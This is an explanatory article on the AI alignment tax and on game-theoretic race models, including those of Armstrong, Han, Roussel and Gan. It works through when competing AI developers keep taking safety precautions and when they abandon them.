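# Thresholds in the alignment tax: when AI races stay safe and when they turn reckless

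## What the alignment tax is and what a threshold in it means

The alignment tax is the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to make its AI system safe. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, and the work takes researchers, computing power and time that could otherwise go into a stronger product. A developer bears this tax even without competitors, but in a race it is also a disadvantage, because a rival that skips the safety work may finish first.

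Suppose two laboratories are equally close to building a system powerful enough to do great harm if it goes wrong. A testing programme would remove the danger but take three months, and that delay is the alignment tax. Each laboratory would be content to run the tests if the other did too, but one that skipped them would gain a three-month lead. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, people in the industry object to restraint because a laboratory that slows its capability research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. The force of this objection should depend on the size of the tax. Hardly anyone would gamble to avoid a delay of one afternoon, but nearly everyone might to avoid a delay of five years, so there is a threshold somewhere in between. Researchers who model AI races disagree about where the threshold lies, what shape it has, and whether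 fierce competition reduces it to zero.

### Where the term comes from

Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Christiano described a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent, and defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The talk, published in writing as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), also covered ways to reduce that cost. Christiano credited the notion to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, and the essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* divides the credit the same way.

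The trade-off is older than the name. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled it mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, six years before the talk. Later modellers adopted Christiano's phrase, sometimes changing it slightly. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), for example, use "safety tax" in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*.

The alignment tax includes money, but *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, also counts developer time, extra computing power and lost performance. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system; at the maximum, aligning the system removes all of its performance. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates lost performance, the expense of doing the alignment work, and the time that passes before a trained model is fit to deploy. A method can have a low tax of one kind and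 a high tax of another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* gives the example of training state-of-the-art systems to have human values, which its author expects to reduce performance only a little but to take longer to get working than other approaches.

The tax can even vanish. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Buyers are unlikely to want a car that otherwise performs well but crashes, so its developer has little to gain from skimping on safety.

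### How race models represent it

Armstrong and colleagues model the alignment tax as a deduction from a team's score. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability of disaster is then 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team that takes every precaution therefore scores one point lower than it would have with none.

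*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the tax as the speed a developer gives up to be safe. A safe developer moves one step per round and an unsafe one moves more, say 1.5, so a race of 100 steps takes the safe developer 100 rounds and the unsafe one about 67. Safety also lowers the developer's payoff slightly in each round.

Gan measures the tax in months of delay. Laboratories in this model divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, and a laboratory that puts less into capability finishes later. The delay can improve safety because knowledge of how to control AI builds up, but each extra month is also a month of living with a dangerous system.

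### Nash equilibrium in a two-by-two race

To work out how racers will behave, modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no racer can gain by changing only its own choice. This shows which combinations of choices would last, but not which of them the racers will reach.

Suppose that, for the two laboratories with the three-month testing programme, a win without disaster is worth 1, a loss without disaster is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1 to both. A laboratory that pays the tax never causes a disaster. One that skips it and wins causes a disaster 15% of the time, the figure that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adopts for a country that races. When both make the same choice, each wins half the time. When only one skips the tax, suppose its lead lets it win 68% of the time. The table gives one laboratory's average payoff;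 the other's is the same with the choices swapped.

| | Rival pays the tax | Rival skips the tax |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay the tax** | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| **Skip the tax** | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The 0.48, for instance, is a 68 percent chance of winning multiplied by the value of a win, which is 0.70 (0.85 minus 0.15) after counting the risk of disaster. If the rival pays the tax, paying is slightly better than skipping it (0.50 against 0.48), so two careful laboratories have no reason to change. This is a safe equilibrium. If the rival skips the tax, skipping is better (0.28 against 0.22), so two careless laboratories have no reason to change either, which makes this a reckless equilibrium. Both laboratories would prefer the safe equilibrium, where each gets 0.50 instead of 0.28.

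With the same payoffs, changing only the value of the lead can remove either equilibrium. If the laboratory that skips the tax wins 95 times in 100, it gets 0.67 against a careful rival, and the safe equilibrium disappears. Each laboratory, following its own interest, then averages 0.28 when both could have had 0.50. If the laboratory that skips the tax wins only 56 times in 100, one that pays it against a careless rival gets 0.36, and the reckless equilibrium disappears instead. With these payoffs, the reckless equilibrium appears at about 63 wins in 100, and the safe one disappears at about 71.

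### A kink, a jump and a band

A threshold can be a kink, a point at which the risk of disaster starts to rise from zero. Armstrong and colleagues find one in the case where no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Every team takes full precautions until the tax reaches a certain size, then cuts them gradually as the tax grows. For two teams that would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster, that size is half the range over which their capabilities vary. If a developer or regulator slightly misjudges where a kink is, the consequences are also slight.

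When the threshold is a jump, going slightly past it can shift most developers from safe to unsafe work. In Han and colleagues' model, developers choose either safe or unsafe work, and they copy whichever strategy does better. Suppose the prize is large and close at hand, and a developer who always cuts corners has a 75 percent chance of a ruinous setback. Safe development prevails as long as cutting corners makes a developer less than a third faster. Above a third, unsafe development takes over, with no intermediate stage where most developers are only somewhat careless.

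In the two-by-two race, there is a band of taxes over which the safe and the reckless equilibrium both exist. Roussel and colleagues explain the idea with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Either shop is a stable choice once both are there. Inside the band, each racer does what it expects the other to do, so the size of the tax does not settle the outcome. The outcome also depends on what the racers did before. Suppose two laboratories have fallen into skipping the programme because a lead won 95 times in 100, and the figure then drops to 68. The safe equilibrium exists again, but neither laboratory gains by being the first to adopt the programme. Without an agreement, the figure would have to fall below 63 before they changed course.

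### Four things that "intense competition" can mean

Commentators often call a race intense without saying what they mean. They may mean that much depends on who wins, which Armstrong and colleagues measure with enmity. Enmity runs from 0, for a team that does not care who succeeds, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Or they may mean that there are many rivals, which usually raises the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more rivals.

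Rivals may also be close in capability. Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to sprint strongest when two countries are nearly level, and Jensen and colleagues warn that a subsidy which helps a weaker developer catch up can lead both sides to cut corners. A small lead may also decide the contest. Gan measures how much a lead matters with a number called the contest sensitivity. At zero, the winner is random regardless of who arrives first, and as the number grows, the first to arrive becomes almost certain to win. At Gan's value of 0.075 per month, a laboratory one year ahead has 2.5 times its rival's odds of taking the prize.

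| Meaning | Armstrong and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes in who wins | Enmity | Winner's advantage | Prize as a share of total value |
| Many rivals | Number of teams | Always two | Number of laboratories |
| Close rivals | Gap between the top two | Capability gap | Laboratories start level |
| A small lead decides | Highest score always wins | Uncertainty over who wins | Contest sensitivity |

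A race can be close even when the stakes are low, and the stakes can be high even when one side is far ahead. For example, two firms can be level in a market where customers switch freely to whichever model comes out next, so that a month's lead is worth little, while two hostile governments can be years apart and still regard each other's victory as a calamity. The distinction matters for the tax because closeness and contest sensitivity change how many races a careful developer loses, whereas the stakes change how bad each loss is.

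### Why "5 percent" means nothing on its own

Whether a 5 percent tax is small depends on what is being measured, because the same tax can take a different percentage of computing power than of time. In Gan's calibration, a laboratory that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. Halving the research share therefore adds only about 23 percent to the time needed.

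The useful measure is the relative tax, which is the tax divided by either the typical difference in capability between rival developers or the randomness in who wins. Giving up 5 points of capability will seldom change who comes first if rivals typically differ by 20 points, but it will usually make the leader lose if they differ by 2.

Roussel and colleagues define B as (1 − s)/σ, the tax divided by the uncertainty about who will win. Here s is the safety level of a country that races, so the tax, 1 − s, is the head start it gets by not pausing. If two countries are level and only one pauses, that one wins with probability 1/(1 + e^B). With a tax of 0.05 and σ at 0.1, B is 0.5 and the country that pauses still wins 38 percent of the time. With the same tax and σ at 0.01, B is 5 and it wins less than 1 percent of the time.

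Multiplying the months lost to a delay by Gan's contest sensitivity likewise gives the relative tax. The next table does this for the three-month testing programme, using the payoffs of the two-by-two race.

| Contest sensitivity (per month) | Relative tax | Chance that the laboratory skipping the tax wins | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.225 | 56% | Safe only |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 68% | Safe and reckless |
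| 1 | 3 | 95% | Reckless only |

Gan chose 0.075 so that the model would reproduce an assumed racing speed, and nobody has measured the true value, so the table cannot show which row describes today's laboratories. It does show that the same alignment tax can be easily tolerable in one contest and ruinous in another. A measured loss of a few points on a benchmark could likewise be either, and we can't tell which until someone also measures how far apart the rivals are.

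### Four views of the threshold

One view, which starts from Armstrong and colleagues, is that rivals accept the full tax as long as it is small compared with the differences in capability between them. Han and colleagues' model supports a harsher view: if the fastest developer takes everything, a careful developer loses the prize even when it is only slightly slower, so no tax is small enough by itself to keep developers safe. A third view is that there are two stable outcomes and trust determines which one occurs, as in the single-shot game of Roussel and colleagues. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the related question of whether restraint can last in a race played over time, where research creates a risk of disaster shared by all. A fourth view, which Gan's results illustrate, is that laboratories respond to more effective safety work by racing faster,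 which cancels part of the added safety.

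## The view that a small enough tax keeps rivals safe

A developer that cuts corners improves its chance of winning but makes the win worth less, because a disaster would hurt it too. If the tax is small, cutting corners barely improves that chance, so a self-interested developer should take full precautions even without a law or treaty. The strongest support for this view is a 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, published in *AI & Society* in 2016, because its assumptions are harsh. The teams cannot make agreements, the team with the highest score always wins, and enmity can be so strong that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

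### The tax as a share of the capability range

The model has n teams, each with a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level s. If the team wins, its system works with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e is enmity.

Capabilities range over μ points, and full safety always uses up one of them, so the relative tax is 1/μ. Full safety uses up a tenth of the range if μ is 10 and half if μ is 2. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes μ as the average difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

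The capabilities of two teams differ by a third of μ on average. At a relative tax of 0.1, full safety sets a team back by about 30 percent of that gap. A careful team can often lose that much and still win because it is better at building AI. It could not do so in a race decided by speed alone, where reckless teams are always faster.

### The threshold when no team knows its capability

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams are then in the same position, so in an equilibrium where they all choose the same safety level s, each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

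Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win gains it es. The expected benefit is therefore ε × es/μ. But the cut also makes the team's system less likely to work in races it would have won anyway. The team had a 1/n chance of winning, and its system is now ε less likely to work, so this reduces its expected payoff by ε/n.

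If every team is at full safety, s is 1, and a small cut does not pay as long as e/μ is no larger than 1/n. Full safety is therefore an equilibrium if and only if

relative tax = 1/μ ≤ 1/(en).

Above this threshold, teams reduce their safety until the gains and losses from doing so balance, at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). For two teams with enmity 1, the threshold is 0.5. At a relative tax of 0.55 the probability of disaster is 9 percent, and at a relative tax of 1 it is 50 percent. Five teams with the same enmity have a threshold of 0.2. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles both thresholds, to 1 for two teams and 0.4 for five.

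These thresholds are high. At a relative tax of 0.5, full safety sets each of two teams back by one and a half times the average gap between them, yet both still choose it. The better team would often lose the race if it alone chose full safety, but neither team knows whether it is the better one. Each expects to win half the time without cutting safety, and cutting it would make those wins less valuable.

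So far the argument covers only tiny cuts, and a team might still gain by dropping most of its precautions at once. To check, suppose that the tax is exactly at the threshold, every rival takes full precautions, and one team cuts its safety by d. Let δ be d/μ, the cut as a share of the capability range. The team's chance of winning rises from 1/n to 1/n + δ − δⁿ/n. Its advantage from winning falls from e to e − d, because its own success is now less likely. Multiplying the two gives the part of its payoff that depends on the cut:

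(e/n) × (1 + nδ − δⁿ) × (1 − nδ).

With no cut, this equals e/n. With a cut, it is at most (e/n)(1 − n²δ²) if nδ ≤ 1, and it is negative for larger cuts, so no cut benefits the team. For example, if a team with one bitter rival halves its safety, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 72 percent, but its system then works only half the time, so its expected payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.36. If it dropped every precaution, it would win 87.5 percent of the time, but every win would end in disaster. When the tax is below the threshold, the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by even less.

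Below the threshold, there is also no reckless equilibrium in which all teams choose the same lower level of safety, because each team would gain by being a little more careful. Teams therefore don't need to trust each other.

The threshold is this high partly because the model assumes that a system built without precautions always causes a disaster. If it does so with probability r, a winner that gives up a unit of safety loses only r, and the threshold falls to r/(en). At 15 percent, the risk in the two-by-two race described earlier, the threshold is 0.075 for two bitter rivals and 0.03 for five. The teams' choices depend on how dangerous they believe their systems are, so a team that thinks its unprotected system is harmless will not accept even a tiny tax.

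### What knowledge of capability does to the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability but nobody else's. A weak team rarely wins without cutting corners, so it has little to lose by cutting them. A strong team expects to win anyway, so cutting corners would endanger wins it would have had without doing so. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at full safety.

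For two teams with enmity 1, this means that a team with a capability of 1 takes half the possible precautions and a team with 2 or more takes all of them. Some teams fall below 2 however large μ is, so the risk never reaches zero. But the more capable team always wins, which means that a dangerous winner can emerge only if both teams are weak. At a relative tax of 0.1, capabilities run from 0 to 10 and both teams fall below 2 in 4 percent of races. A third of those races end in disaster, which makes 1.3 percent overall. In general, for small taxes, the risk is

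((en − e + 1)/μ)ⁿ / (n + 1),

so it falls as the n-th power of the tax. Halving a small tax divides the risk by 4 with two teams and by 32 with five.

The race is more dangerous when all teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s −Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. It lets the leader win only if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, capped at full safety. With enmity 1 and a lead of 0.2 points, the winning system works only 20 percent of the time.

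A near tie is therefore dangerous however small the tax. Lowering the tax only makes near ties proportionally rarer. For small taxes, the risk is about n × e × tax/2. With two bitter rivals at a relative tax of 0.1, the lead is under one point in 19 percent of races, and about half of those end in disaster.

The next table gives the probability of disaster at enmity 1, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

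| Teams | Relative tax | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.1 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| Two | 0.2 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Two | 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Five | 0.1 | 0% | 0.5% | 21.9% |
| Five | 0.2 | 0% | 16.7% | 38.5% |
| Five | 0.5 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Five | 1 | 80% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

At a tax of 0.1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk if each team knows only its own capability. But it more than doubles the risk if capabilities are public, because with five teams, the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind.

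Disaster is sometimes less likely when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a relative tax of 1, the probability of disaster is 42 percent when all capabilities are public and 56 percent when each team knows only its own. Teams that partly welcome a rival's success have less reason to compete over a narrow lead, but a weak team that cannot see its rival's capability still takes risks.

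So only the version of the model that assumes teams know nothing about capability has a tax below which the risk is exactly zero. Armstrong and colleagues defended that assumption in 2013 by arguing that organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. The assumption fits today's laboratories less well, since they sell competing products and publish test scores. When capabilities are public, keeping the risk of disaster to 1 percent requires a relative tax of no more than about 0.01 for two bitter rivals and about 0.004 for five. A small tax still means a small risk, but the tax must be much smaller than when teams know nothing about capability.

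### When it is safer to reveal capabilities

The public case is so dangerous partly because the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop this assumption for a race between two states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a higher score still improves a state's chance of winning, but luck also matters. How much it matters depends on the contest sensitivity, which they call decisiveness and write as m.

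Revealing capabilities now has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind sees little point in sacrificing safety for a race it will probably lose. States that discover they are close sacrifice safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless small leads are decisive. In their main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public capabilities are safer than private ones when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

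At a value of 6, which is quite high, a state that is a tenth of a point ahead wins 65 percent of the time. The average gap between the two states in this example is 0.48 points, and a state with that lead wins about 95 percent of the time. Publicity is therefore the safer policy unless a typical lead almost guarantees victory.

Luck makes the biggest difference when two states are evenly matched. If the higher score always wins, each has to undercut the other on safety, and safety collapses. If a slightly higher score only slightly improves the odds, neither gains much by undercutting, so both quickly become more careful as m falls. A state that knows only its own capability reacts more slowly. If it is weak, it believes it is probably behind and keeps taking risks.

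The switch at 6 may not hold for other taxes. The relative tax in the example is 0.69, which is above the no-information threshold of 0.56 in a race without luck. At these values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are public or private, so secrecy starts with no advantage. At a relative tax of 0.1, the risk without luck is 1.3 percent when capabilities are private and 9.7 percent when they are public, so it might take much more luck to make publicity the safer option.

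Luck also brings back a region with no risk at all, which supports the view that a small tax is safe. Suppose a state with a probability W of winning cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Under Emery-Xu and colleagues' contest formula, its chance of winning rises by ε × m × W(1 − W). Each extra win is worth at most 1, while the loss on races it would have won anyway is ε × W. If m is 1 or less, the loss is always larger, so each state does best by taking full precautions, whatever its rival does and whatever either of them knows. At m = 1, a state that drops all precautions against a careful and equally capable rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent, but if it wins, disaster follows. A threshold can therefore exist even when everyone knows everything, provided the tax is small compared with the luck in the contest.

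Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War races to illustrate the effects of information. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was mass-producing long-range missiles. The United States could not check this, and its Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. The Americans responded by building quickly. By 1961 they had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Credible disclosure of the large gap might have prevented a race. In the satellite race, however, public information sped up the American effort. The two sides were close when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, also in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite, failing in a December test and succeeding in January.

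These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because the authors chose them as illustrations. Also, in the missile race, a country built more weapons because it believed it was behind, which is different from building each weapon less safely. Still, the cases make it plausible that not knowing a rival's position can be as dangerous as knowing the rival is close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend disclosure for novel technologies, where progress is uncertain and small leads matter little. They expect secrecy to become safer in a race's final stages, when developers know what works. In 2023 they judged AI to be early in its race, citing experts who thought human-level systems were decades away. Forecasts are now much shorter, so their reasoning supports disclosing AI capabilities less strongly than it did then.

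They also find that the threshold is lower when the loser's precautions matter. The older model counts only the winner's precautions, but a laboratory that is losing can also cause a disaster during its own tests. If both sides' precautions count equally, the no-information threshold for two bitter rivals falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Each state's precautions still slow it down just as much in the race, but half of their benefit now goes to making the rival's victory safe, which a bitter enemy doesn't value.

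### The case for research that lowers the tax

If developers accept small taxes and refuse large ones, research that lowers the tax can prevent disasters without anyone having to enforce safety. According to LessWrong's reference page, Christiano divides the possible responses to the tax in two. Developers can become willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it until they are. One way to reduce it is to speed up work on the kinds of AI that are easier to align. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier made a similar suggestion. They thought the technology largely determines how much capability matters in a race, so people could do little to change that, and the best option was to steer research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

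Christiano sets the demanding goal of shrinking the alignment tax towards zero, as a share of total cost, as AI systems become more powerful. He expects that society could and would accept some tax, but that agreement becomes harder to reach as the tax rises. He still aims at zero because researchers can usually tell whether a method would impose no tax, but find it very hard to predict how large a substantial tax would be. The race models add a second reason. Nobody has measured μ or the contest sensitivity for today's laboratories, so a researcher who aimed for a tax just under the threshold would not know how low the tax had to be.

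The effect of a given reduction depends on where it starts. For five bitter rivals who know nothing about capability, cutting the relative tax from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of disaster only from 80 to 60 percent. Cutting it from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the probability to zero, so further reductions change nothing. If the same five know each other's capabilities, every reduction lowers the risk but none eliminates it, and a cut from 0.2 to 0.1 still leaves it at 22 percent. A research programme could therefore make real progress for years with little effect on the outcome, then have a large effect near the end. These figures assume that developers do not use the savings to race faster.

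Leike makes the commercial argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If several companies start with roughly equal language models and one loses some performance to alignment, customers who care about that performance have a reason to leave. Switching is especially easy for businesses that use a model through an API. In such a market, Leike writes, "even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive". This is consistent with the race model, in which μ is small when companies are roughly equal, so the relative tax is large. Leike's example is the image generators of 2022. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with stricter safety measures, which also blocked some legitimate uses, and its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney spread more widely. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

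Leike adds that lost performance, expense and delay cost a developer sales or investment even when it has no rivals. The race model leaves out these losses. In the model, a team with no rivals would always take full precautions, so the model's tax thresholds are probably too high for commercial developers.

A large tax can be acceptable where a system does not have to compete. Leike's example is AI that does alignment research. If this research would cost 1 percent of what it takes to develop the next AI system, and aligning the AI that does it adds 1,000 percent to that cost, the total is still only 11 percent of the next system's development cost. Leike thinks a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times could be tolerable for this work in some circumstances. Delay remains a problem, because developers would have to slow down or pause together if alignment research fell behind capabilities.

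Since the threshold is 1/(en), lowering enmity or the number of teams can also bring a given tax within the safe range. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, and merging teams into joint projects. For example, if five bitter rivals merge into two teams, and enmity and the tax stay the same, the no-information threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

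Bova and colleagues analyse windfall clauses as a way to lower enmity. Under such a clause, every firm promises to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI, which makes losing the race less bad. Suppose that two bitter rivals each pledge half, and that each regards the winner's donations to good causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, which raises the no-information threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. At a relative tax of 0.8, the probability of disaster falls from 37.5 percent to zero. Each firm's expected payoff also rises from 0.31 to 0.55, because removing the danger is worth more to the firms than the money they give up.

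In this analysis the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs it, so no firm risks being the only one to give its profits away. Enforcement is the harder problem because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a firm that had made such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings that would hold it to its pledge. If its rivals expect this, the pledge does not lower their enmity, and the threshold does not change.

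## The view that no tax is small enough when the fastest takes everything

A careful developer may still win a race despite a small tax if it is more capable or luckier than its rivals. Han and colleagues model a race where neither can help, because all developers are equally capable and the fastest always wins. The only way to be faster is to cut corners, so a safe developer loses to an unsafe one even if the difference in speed is tiny. Unless cutting corners is very dangerous, reckless development prevails at any tax above zero, so reducing the tax has little effect.

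### A race decided by speed alone

Two developers must each complete W steps. A safe developer completes one step per round and an unsafe one completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. A safe developer therefore gives up a share 1 − 1/s of the speed it could have, and this share is the alignment tax. The tax is a third if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, and about 5 percent if it is 1.05 times as fast.

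The first developer to finish takes a prize, B, and developers that tie split it. A developer that always cuts corners has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its gains, while a safe developer has no such risk. Both also earn money from products they sell along the way, and safe work has a small cost in each round. This income and cost hardly matter when the prize is large and near. In one of the model's main examples, the prize is worth 100 per round, while the whole market for interim products is worth 4.

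Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so finishing sooner in itself raises a developer's payoff. The table gives one developer's payoff when interim income is negligible, in units of B/W, which is what a safe developer would earn per round by winning the whole prize.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

The results depend on the assumption that a safe developer gets none of the prize if its rival is unsafe, whether the safe developer is 50 percent or 1 percent slower.

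### When safety is better, stable or likely to spread

Two safe developers get 1/2 each, and two unsafe ones get (1 − p)s/2 each. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safety is worthwhile only if the danger of cutting corners exceeds the tax. This comparison includes only the developers' own payoffs, so if a disaster also hurt the public, safety would be worthwhile at lower levels of danger.

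Even when safety is better for the group, one developer may gain by abandoning it. Against a safe rival, a developer that starts cutting corners gets (1 − p)s instead of 1/2. Mutual safety is therefore an equilibrium if

p > 1 − 1/(2s).

Han and colleagues do not give this condition, but it follows from their payoffs. Mutual recklessness is an equilibrium at every level of danger unless ruin is certain, because a developer that turns safe against a reckless rival gets nothing. So the reckless equilibrium exists whenever the safe one does.

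To find out which of them prevails, Han and colleagues assume that developers imitate success. They simulate a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's, and the further it is behind, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. In the long run, the population spends most of its time playing the risk-dominant strategy, which is the one that does better against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Adding up each row of the table shows that safety is risk-dominant if 1/2 exceeds (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, which means

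p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Suppose p is 0.6 and unsafe work is 5 percent faster. Two safe developers get 0.50 each, and one that switched to unsafe work would get 0.42, so mutual safety is an equilibrium. But against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer gets 0.25 on average and an unsafe one gets 0.315. Safe development spreads only if more than about 72 percent of developers are already safe. Random experiments can therefore undo safety more easily than they can restore it, since they need to convert only about 28 percent of developers from safe to unsafe work, compared with about 72 percent in the other direction.

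A few laboratories in a single decisive race have no earlier races to learn from, so a model based on imitation describes them poorly. But a laboratory that thought its rival equally likely to choose either option would make the same comparison and reach the same decision.

Han and colleagues use the limits for group benefit and for imitation to divide races into three zones. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the compliance zone lies above a danger of 78 percent, where safety is best for the group and also spreads. The innovation zone lies below 33 percent, where speed is best for the group and also spreads. The dilemma zone lies between them, where safety is best for the group but recklessness spreads. They recommend enforcing safety only in the dilemma zone. Under the equilibrium condition, safety could persist for a while after a regulator had established it and left if the danger is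 between 67 and 78 percent, but below 67 percent developers would start to abandon it at once.

### What happens as the tax approaches zero

The next table shows how much faster unsafe work can be before safety fails each test. The 15 percent danger comes from the two-by-two race described earlier.

| Danger (p) | Safety is better for the group | Mutual safety is an equilibrium | Imitation selects safety |
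|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | s below 10 (tax below 90%) | s below 5 (tax below 80%) | s below 3.33 (tax below 70%) |
| 0.6 | s below 2.5 (tax below 60%) | s below 1.25 (tax below 20%) | No value of s |
| 0.15 | s below 1.18 (tax below 15%) | No value of s | No value of s |

When the danger is 90 percent, developers will accept very large taxes. When it is 60 percent, cutting the tax from 30 to 10 percent creates a safe equilibrium, but imitation still leads developers away from it. When it is 15 percent, no reduction in the tax creates a safe equilibrium.

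As s approaches 1 and the tax shrinks toward zero, the danger needed for safety to benefit the group also falls to zero. But the danger needed for a safe equilibrium falls only to 1/2, and the danger needed for imitation to select safety falls only to 2/3. These last two limits no longer apply when the tax is exactly zero, because safe and unsafe developers then tie and split the prize. Because of this jump, removing the last 1 percent of the tax can achieve more than removing all the rest.

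The size of the tax matters in this model only because payoffs are per round, which makes a faster race more rewarding. If developers cared about the prize but not when they received it, the limits would be 0, 1/2 and 2/3 at every positive tax. A 1 percent tax and a 50 percent tax would then have the same effect, since either would make a developer lose the race.

### More developers, shared losses and distant prizes

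Additional developers make the problem worse. With N developers, imitation selects safety if

p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s),

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. At a near-zero tax, the danger has to exceed 67 percent for two developers, 82 percent for three, 91 percent for five and 97 percent for ten. The more developers there are, the likelier it is that at least one cuts corners, and one is enough to deprive all the safe developers of the prize. The limit for group benefit does not change, so the dilemma zone grows at the expense of the compliance zone.

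When the prize is near, safety does no better if a disaster also hurts the rivals of the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues let a disaster destroy some or all of a safe rival's gains, and find that the limits stay the same. The safe rival had already lost the prize, so it has almost nothing left to lose. A disaster in this version can destroy only what a developer has gained in the race, so it is much milder than the catastrophes that most writers on AI risk have in mind.

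The model's treatment of private losses also makes safety less rewarding, because nobody gets the prize if an unsafe developer finishes first and then fails. In many markets, competitors would gain the failed firm's customers. If setbacks struck developers independently and a surviving rival took the prize, mutual recklessness at a near-zero tax would stop being an equilibrium once the danger exceeded about 41 percent.

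Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, find that unsafe development becomes much rarer in networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Placing developers on a grid, where each competes only with its neighbours, barely changes the results of the original model, in which all developers compete with one another. They suggest that regulators could steer a whole industry by influencing a well-chosen minority. This offers limited comfort for advanced AI, because their networks have about 1,000 developers, while the handful of leading laboratories all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model.

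The results change most when the prize is far off, so that developers care mainly about income from interim products. They share this income in proportion to their speed, so a slightly slower developer earns only slightly less. If unsafe work is 5 percent faster and safety costs a developer 1 percent of the total market in each round, imitation selects safety over recklessness once the danger exceeds about 4 percent with a distant prize, compared with 68 percent with a near one. In Han and colleagues' own model, therefore, developers stay safe when the tax is small, provided that they compete for market share and not for a single prize.

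A distant prize also gives retaliation a chance to work. Some developers in the model start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. This does not help them when the prize is near, because a rival that cuts corners in the first round gets half a step ahead and wins the entire prize, even if the retaliating developer matches its speed from then on. When the prize is distant, half a step makes almost no difference, and the threat of retaliation makes recklessness less attractive. In Han and colleagues' example, where unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and safety costs a quarter of the interim market, retaliating developers prevail over reckless ones once the danger exceeds 25 percent. Unconditionally safe developers prevail only once it exceeds 64 percent. Unsafe development gives the group a higher payoff up to a danger of 50 percent, so Han and colleagues conclude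 that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in such races.

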